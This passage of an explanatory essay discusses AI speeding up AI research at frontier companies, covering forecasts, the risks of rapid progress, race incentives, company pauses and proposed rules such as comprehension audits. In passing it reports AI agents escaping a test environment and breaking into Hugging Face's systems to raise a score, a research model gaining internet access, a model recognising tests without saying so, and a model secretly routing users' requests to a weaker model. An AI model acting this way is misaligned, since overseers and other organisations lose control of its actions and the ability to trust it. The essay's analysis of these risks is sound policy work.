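Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, instead asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must advance three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some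 uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, and she finds the match surprisingly good. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included other developers' models, software must advance 1.8 times as fast and labour needs to rise only about threefold. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it cannot show that it did.

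### What researchers and forecasters expect

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers.

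Forecasters in 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. If METR's later estimate for Anthropic is right, the company had already gone from the normal pace of progress to twice that pace within about a year, which makes the 8% look too low.

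METR's assessment surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. By contrast, Anthropic's Jack Clark had already estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

Some predictions now put this much sooner. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work could take far longer than the first.

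*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Compute for experiments would be the first candidate, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether METR's reasons would hold at other companies.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts sharply. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every author now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also put the chance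 that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The main evidence for the forecasts with the shortest timelines is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year also rests on METR's assessment of Anthropic. These forecasts therefore add little independent support to one another, and if Anthropic's acceleration turns out to come mostly from better reasoning training, the case for the shortest timelines would be much weaker.

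## What does the speed of improvement add to the risks and benefits?

Faster progress brings the benefits of powerful AI sooner but leaves less time to prepare for each new danger. Powerful AI would bring both risks and benefits at any pace. An AI system that could help someone attack a power grid would be dangerous whether it arrived in 2027 or 2037, and a cure would work equally well if discovered in either year.

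Slower progress is not automatically safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, so it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far AI advances, not on how fast. In Gan's model the hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which the whole advance carries a step hazard of 0.5 and each month adds a state hazard of 0.01:

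| How the advance happens | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 18 months | 0.68 | 49% |
| In 36 months, with no better safeguards | 0.86 | 58% |
| In 36 months, with safeguards that halve both hazards | 0.43 | 35% |

Taking twice as long to improve AI makes things worse unless people use the extra time to improve safeguards. The case against rapid acceleration therefore depends on the claim that AI would improve faster than safety research, defences and laws could.

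*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that society falls steadily further behind only if AI capabilities keep growing faster than the means of controlling them. Even if new capabilities arrive faster than society can respond to each one, existing safeguards may already cover them, or developers may hold a model back until new safeguards are ready.

### Defences that need factories, trials or laws

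Suppose forecasters can see a dangerous capability coming three model generations ahead, and a defence takes 12 months to prepare. If a new generation appears every six months, they have 18 months' warning, which is enough time to prepare the defence. If one appears every month, they have three months' warning, and the capability arrives nine months before the defence is ready.

AI could close this gap by speeding up the defence too, but it can speed up some defences much more than others. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. According to War on the Rocks (2026), researchers can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine, the type many countries used against Covid-19, within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic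 sequence. Even an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would save only those hours, and the trials and manufacturing would still take months.

Some biological defences don't need factories. Governments could restrict access to the most sensitive biological data, for example, though this might slow medical research. A RAND Corporation researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggests tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data.

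Software is easier to defend quickly because a developer can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, note that defenders with early access to a new model can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities. They think such advance repair would be much harder in biology.

Software patches only help once someone installs them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that critical infrastructure can run on unpatched software for years or even decades, because operators cannot shut the system down or the original developer has gone out of business. Attackers face delays as well. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) observes that they already scan networks automatically, and that a phishing attack has to wait for someone to fall for it. So it is hard to say whether faster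 AI would favour attackers or defenders in software, whereas attackers have a clearer advantage in biology.

Laws and labour markets also adapt slowly. AI can help draft a law, but legislators still have to agree on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, and that governments in a hurry might pass restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Cunningham and colleagues compare this displacement with the surge of Chinese imports into the United States, which some economists think did more damage because it came so quickly. But a sudden acceleration could also push governments into reforms they had long put off.

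### Oversight when AI does the research

The second argument is about control of the research itself:

1. As AI does more of the research, people see less of it directly and lose practice at it.
2. AI systems produce far more work than people can read.
3. People therefore rely on other AI systems to summarise and check the work.
4. If these checks miss a flaw in a model, that model goes on to help build its successor and may pass the flaw on.

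Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much of AI researchers' output people could read. Ten thousand AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (short fragments of text) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of AI researchers grew with the world's supply of AI chips, the share people could read would fall to about a millionth within four years.

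These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because most of the text would be rough work that nobody needs to read. The head of a large laboratory doesn't read every line its staff write. But at this scale, an AI system would have to pick out the important parts. Lermen also notes that people tend to stop checking an automatic process that has worked well so far.

This problem comes mainly from automation rather than speed, because a fully automated laboratory would write more than people could read even if it made slow progress. Speed adds to the danger by leaving less time to test each model before it starts work on the next.

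Current systems already give some reason for concern. The OpenAI agents described earlier left their test environment in July 2026 and then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A laboratory that relied on such agents would need them to stay within limits.

Automation also risks speeding up capability research more than alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Lermen's reasoning is that AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, and alignment research has fewer reliable measures of success. For example, a model that behaves honestly in a test may have recognised that it is being tested. When Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

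Automation could change the order in which dangerous capabilities and safeguards arrive if it speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous capability is four years away and the safeguard against it is two years away. If automation makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the capability arrives in about five months and the safeguard in twelve.

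The size of the difference is unknown. AI agents have done well on some safety problems. In the Anthropic project described earlier, they far outperformed two human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports further success on ten known failures. All of these problems came with a way to measure progress, and according to the paper, its results may not carry over to open-ended research.

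*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why the remaining problems could be hard to detect. Developers train research agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. A company could end up with a convincing but wrong argument that its next model is safe, even if no AI system tried to deceive anyone.

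### A short lead that grows

Today, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has a somewhat better product. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

The 17-month example from earlier shows how a short lead could become a large one, but only if the loop accelerates strongly. If two companies follow the same accelerating path six months apart, the leader's software is at first about two and a half times as good as its rival's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, after about 17 months, its software is about 50 times as good. In the version where progress fades, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 1.7 times over the same period.

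A wide gap in AI capabilities could undermine the checks between states, companies and branches of government, which Chan and colleagues argue only work while nobody can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. A company could gain enormous economic or political influence with models that outsiders have never seen. Fist and Khan say that developers already seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A government that had automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power.

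If rivals expect rapid AI progress to leave them helpless in a year, they may threaten or attack the leader now, even if the leader never intended to use its advantage against them. So the prospect of a rapid acceleration could be dangerous even if the acceleration never happens.

A lead might not last, because methods leak, staff change jobs and competitors copy one another. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best private ones. But in a fast acceleration, even four months would be a large gap. A stronger reason to doubt that a lead would matter so much is that superior software does not instantly produce weapons, factories or soldiers. Rivals could catch up while the leader was turning its advantage into power. The danger is therefore greatest in areas such as hacking, where better software is useful immediately.

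### The case for going faster

Supporters of rapid progress point to the people who would benefit from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei nevertheless wants to slow the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention can keep up.

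Faster AI improvement could make the world safer in some ways. AI might accelerate safety research and help people repair software, forecast dangers or find common ground in political disputes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it would prolong our exposure to them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools that find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

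The economy may also change more slowly than AI does. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that only people can do. Computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but productivity has not grown as much because people still have to decide what to compute. A simulation by Jones and Tonetti, summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, suggests that weak links could delay explosive economic growth by 75 years. Amodei expects much faster change, but he too thinks that human-level AI will take a while to spread through society, according to Fortune (2026).

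If so, workers and governments would have more time to adapt than the pace of AI research suggests. But slow diffusion also weakens the argument for speed, because a cure that AI discovers a year earlier still has to go through trials and manufacturing. Slow diffusion offers less protection against misuse. A hospital might take years to reorganise its work around AI, while a criminal could use the same model to attack the hospital on the day the model is released. Jones points out that weak links may even speed up the risks, since breaking a single link can do great damage.

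### What is a year of delay worth?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that delay does harm. He compares humanity, which loses about 170,000 people every day, to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would therefore give them more expected years of life than never building it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

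But few people have to choose between now and never, so it is more useful to compare now with a year from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of roughly 8 billion people would die during that year. The table shows how a year's delay would change the expected number of survivors among people alive today, ignoring births. The third column shows the change if successful AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrives. The last column uses the more cautious assumption that it would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths in that year.

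| Risk that AI kills everyone if built now | Share of that risk a year's delay removes | Change in survivors if AI prevents all deaths | Change in survivors if AI prevents a tenth of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | +110 million | +150 million |
| 20% | 2% | −20 million | +30 million |
| 5% | 50% | +140 million | +190 million |
| 5% | 10% | −20 million | +30 million |
| 1% | 50% | −20 million | +30 million |

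In the first row, a year of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves more lives than the delay loses. In the second row, it lowers the risk only to 19.6%, and the delay loses more lives than it saves if AI could stop all deaths at once. If AI could prevent only a tenth of those deaths that soon, delay would be worthwhile in every row. Trials and manufacturing take time, so the last column seems more realistic for the first year, although delay could postpone larger benefits in later years.

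The comparison also leaves out future generations. Häggström criticises Bostrom for this in *Full speed ahead!*, though Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves it for later work. If future generations count, human extinction is far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people, and even a very small reduction in risk could justify a year's delay. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of extinction in return for a much longer life, and argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

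In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers could then study the real system. But a system advanced enough to be worth studying might already be hard to contain, and a company or government would have to stop just when the rewards for continuing were greatest.

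The deepest disagreement is about how much a year of slower development would reduce the risk. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not just one or two.

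Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but Gan shows what follows from different assumptions. His main scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, starts with a 75% risk of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. A company that did safety research first and then developed AI along its usual path could cut this to 8%. Its customers would lose 13% of the value of its services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. In this scenario, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research can halve the hazard from later models every 2.9 months, so a full year would remove about 94% of it. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, a year would remove about a quarter.

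## Why might AI companies not slow down on their own?

A company that speeds up its AI research keeps the profits but bears only part of the risk. Its rivals and the public bear the rest. Even a company whose managers think the race is too dangerous may therefore keep going, because if it stopped alone, it would lose its position and much of the danger would remain.

### A race between two companies

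Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop AI fast or slowly. In this example, with made-up numbers, going fast gains a company 4 points, in customers, investment and a better position for the next round. It also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both companies, and that added risk takes 3 points from each. The table shows one company's total for each combination of choices.

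| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goes slowly | 0 | −3 |
| Company goes fast | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 |

The company is better off by 1 going fast, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and get −2, although both would have gotten 0 by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The same thing happens whenever a company's reward for speed is larger than the damage it does to itself but smaller than the damage all the companies together do to it. The outcome gets worse with more companies. With five, each would still prefer to go fast, and each would gain 4 from speed but lose 15 from the combined damage, ending at −11.

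So far the example leaves out everyone else. Suppose outsiders lose 10 for each company that goes fast. If both do, outsiders lose 20, five times the companies' combined loss, and neither company counts this when it decides. Economists call such harm an external cost. An agreement between the companies would not reliably prevent it. If each company lost only 1 instead of 3 from the shared risk, both could go fast and end at 2. They would then have no reason to agree to slow down, and outsiders would still lose 20.

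OpenAI's agents caused a small harm of this kind to another company in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a better score on a test. Hugging Face had to find and contain the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

### When a company would slow down anyway

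The example assumes that the companies are close rivals, that they choose only once, and that nobody makes them pay for harming others. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result.

A company with a secure lead gains less from speed because its customers have no better alternative. If going fast earned it only 2, it would prefer to go slowly. No frontier developer seems to have such a secure lead. Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI company only in the spring of 2026.

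Companies also face this choice again with every new model, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating. Suppose each goes slowly as long as the other does, and goes fast forever once the other cheats. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this works only if companies can detect cheating and a single round of it can't decide the race. Anthropic doubts the first condition, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A strongly accelerating loop would undermine the second, because a few months of secret progress could create a lead that nobody could close.

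Liability could make a company take harm to outsiders into account. If a company that moved fast had to pay for just 2 of the 10 units of harm it caused them, it would lose 5 units by moving fast and gain only 4. A company would also slow down if most of the risk fell on itself, for instance because a faulty model might destroy its own code. It would then need no agreement with its rivals, since it would gain from caution whatever they did.

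Amodei describes another force, a "race to the top". In his second essay on pacing, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Recklessness earns less than 4 if it drives away good researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them. He also thinks even the safest company's standards are far too low. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

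### What the companies' own staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might move too fast for people to understand or control the results. They also said that, much as in the example, competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

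A letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures from AI staff on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

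The letter is good evidence that the people building frontier AI see the incentive problem as real, but it shows much less about what they would give up to solve it. It does not ask any company to slow down now, or specify what should trigger a slowdown or how long one should last. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option later. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

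### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The new policy promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals.

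In June, Anthropic said instead that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an agreement would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. In the example's terms, Anthropic was offering to move from −2 to 0 but refusing to risk −3.

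Amodei's September essay added that Anthropic would take one step alone, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Limiting the rate of progress would still need coordination across the industry, and he noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised evaluators the same access. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also agreed with Amodei. Matching an offer of access was relatively easy because evaluators can check a company's work without slowing it down.

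On 30 November, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. For a law that would bind all frontier developers, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has accepted on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long, although Amodei calls it an experiment and a first small step.

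Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the longer delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude absurdly short. If an AI that nobody can stop is six generations away, he calculates, these waits would delay it by 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He sides with those who want AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that the writer Scott Alexander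 opposed in *Against SURA*.

In the example, if both companies go fast, they and outsiders lose 24 in total. If one stops, it ends at −3, its rival ends at 1, and outsiders lose 10, for a total loss of 12. Stopping leaves that company 1 worse off but halves the total loss, so a company that cared about outsiders should stop even if its rival doesn't.

That calculation assumes that the rival carries on as before. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would mainly change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. If the remaining company grew so reckless that it cost outsiders 20 by itself, stopping alone would not protect them. The argument over unilateral pauses is therefore largely about whether one company's withdrawal would reduce the total risk or just shift it to another company. A withdrawal might also persuade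 governments to act, which the example leaves out.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a unilateral two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. It had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's safety policy required it to pause development. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

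OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring and safety checks. Fortune (2026) reported that its new tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. According to the technology site tbreak, the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI completed smaller ones and evaluated the results.

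In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses contradict the simplest account of the race, in which no company ever slows down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that, four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI held back anyway, probably in part because it bore much of the risk itself, since another escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention.

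OpenAI overstated its restraint when it called the August pause evidence that it was "pacing model development". The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of the training. OpenAI restarted once it had better controls, and it decided for itself when they were good enough. The pauses show that a company will stop to fix its own systems, which is valuable, but they don't show that it would stop because the whole industry was moving too fast.

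### A limit on other people's research

Anthropic's most direct attempt to weaken the feedback loop restricted its customers. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers learned of this from the system card, the document in which Anthropic discloses a model's safety properties.

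Many objected to the secrecy. Elie Bakouch of the AI company Prime Intellect said that lying to users set a very bad precedent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limit could also hamper people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

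Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, raised a different objection in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, this meant the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed instead that the company with the top model should not use it to develop frontier AI, but everyone else should be able to. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still.

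Howard is right about the imbalance but wrong about the remedy. A close rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. His rule would slow the leader and help its pursuers. This would prevent any one company from getting far ahead, but it would also make the race closer.

Within days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic kept the limit itself, but customers can now see when it affects them. This makes the rule fairer but also weaker, because a developer that wants help with frontier research can buy it from another company.

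### Do limits favour the companies already ahead?

Critics suspect that AI companies warn about their own technology to impress investors or hold back competitors. Anthropic published its June essay days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, said the big AI companies were all jumping on the recursive self-improvement "hype train". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, but the company denies this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. China has dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing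 The Frontier’*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because an equal limit on all companies tends to preserve their current ranking. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to give up their commercial position. Investors don't seem to fear his plans either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the waiting period, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

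Self-interest does not fully explain how AI companies act. Altman and Musk also supported pacing, although a limit that applied equally to every company would make it harder for them to overtake Anthropic. Still, they and Amodei all run established companies, which expensive rules could protect from newcomers. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

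Governments can ask whom a proposed limit would restrain without settling what the companies' motives are, which outsiders cannot do. A waiting period before new models may assist research restrains the company with the best new model most, so a leader that proposes one is offering to give something up. The hidden limit in Fable 5 hindered Anthropic little and its competitors more. A rule can benefit the leading company and still make the public safer, but that company should not decide how strict the rule is or whether anyone has broken it.

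## What could a rule measure, and where could it draw the line?

A rule needs a measure that an inspector can observe and that changes as the feedback loop gets stronger, because nobody can measure the loop's strength well enough to write it into law. The main candidates are the share of research that AI does, the share of compute used for AI labour, the speed of capability gains, how well people understand the work, and AI's scores on research tasks.

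None of these measures is good enough by itself. The scores give early warning but can raise false alarms. The speed of progress is closest to what matters, but it shows a problem late. The most workable line is probably a list of decisions that AI may not make without a person's approval, because an inspector can check it before progress has sped up. Such a list would do more to preserve human control than to slow the loop.

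### Five things to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators, from benchmark scores to staff numbers, and discusses how practical and commercially sensitive each would be. The table draws on these for the five candidates.

| What a rule could measure | Who holds the data | How a company could game it | When it warns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of research done by AI | The developer | Credit people with work that AI led | As automation happens |
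| Share of compute spent on AI labour | The developer | Label research as product work, or buy AI labour from another company | Fairly early |
| Speed of capability gains | Anyone for released models, only the developer for others | Choose slow-moving benchmarks, or leave out the best models | Late |
| People's understanding of the work | The research staff | Rehearse answers | After understanding has declined, but perhaps before it causes harm |
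| Scores on research tasks | Anyone who can run the model | Report selectively, or test the model with poor tools | Early |

**Share of research.** A company can estimate how much of its research AI does by surveying staff or using software that classifies what is on their screens. Both methods can miss some of AI's work. Researchers may understate AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations, and they may stop counting a task as research once AI does all of it. Staff numbers are easier to verify, but they are a very late warning sign. Until AI can do everything, the remaining human work becomes more valuable, so a company may keep hiring while it automates.

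**The share of compute** used to run AI researchers could give an earlier warning, because a company has to assign chips to them before they can speed anything up. But the figure can stay the same while the loop gets stronger. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research compute to run AI researchers. If better software halves the compute each one needs, the company can run twice as many and still report 10%. A regulator would also have to ask how much work that compute does.

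A rule could measure the **speed of capability gains** by tracking algorithmic efficiency. This takes time, and it doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement. It can also miss a plateau, since reaching 50% on a test might take less compute every year while the best score stays at 75%.

**Scores on research tasks.** A model can often do a task in a test before anyone trusts it with the same task at work. But most existing tests cover programming, and real research has vaguer goals and takes longer. High scores show that automation is getting closer, but not how close it is. A more informative experiment would give the same tasks to people, to AI, and to people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as people working with AI, the people would be adding little. Such experiments are expensive because they need many skilled researchers.

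Companies won't want to publish some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that they report confidentially to governments on how AI uses compute and takes part in major decisions, possibly with the data combined into industry-wide totals. These totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important information. In October 2026, for instance, they would have mixed Anthropic's apparent acceleration with Google DeepMind's steady pace.

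### Can anyone explain the work?

A regulator with accurate figures still has to decide when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) therefore proposes a pass-or-fail test for research teams, in which the people responsible for a piece of work have to explain it to an independent expert. There is some reason to think they would find this hard. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

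An audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors work inside the company for months, with access to its code and plans. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method. They pick some at random and others because the records suggest that people barely reviewed them.
2. They study the contribution without telling the people responsible for it.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, too late for the team to learn what it should have known already. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.
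4. The team explains how the contribution works, why its members made the main choices and how it can fail. At least one person must understand each important aspect. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour better than the field as a whole can.
5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

After a failure, the company must hold back every system that depends on the contribution, even from internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the team's right to release anything and require the company to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. To encourage honesty, the rule bars the company from punishing staff for failing.

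A modest number of random audits would detect a general loss of understanding. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, and 17 would find nothing about 42% of the time. Random audits are therefore much better at catching widespread neglect than at finding a single badly understood change that ruins a model. To find such a change, auditors have to deliberately choose the most important contributions.

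Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are struggling to keep up with AI output, although they can understand code without commenting on it. A trial inside a frontier developer would be needed to show whether different auditors give the same team the same grade.

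Comprehension audits would also slow the loop indirectly. If a person has to understand every important contribution, research cannot grow much faster than people's ability to follow it. This limit is looser if auditors demand less detail. One contribution can include the work of hundreds of AI agents, and someone who understands the overall design might pass the audit without reading most of the code. A company could therefore keep automating by putting more and more work into each contribution.

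### Routine work and risky configurations

A rule could instead regulate what AI has permission to do, regardless of how much of the work it does. The same model can be fairly harmless when it suggests code to a programmer and much riskier when it can start training runs without human approval.

The non-profit Institute for Security and Technology is trying to find such dividing lines through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually, through better models, tools and ways of connecting agents, so there may never be an obvious moment to step in. It finds broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how people can tell routine AI development from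 true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

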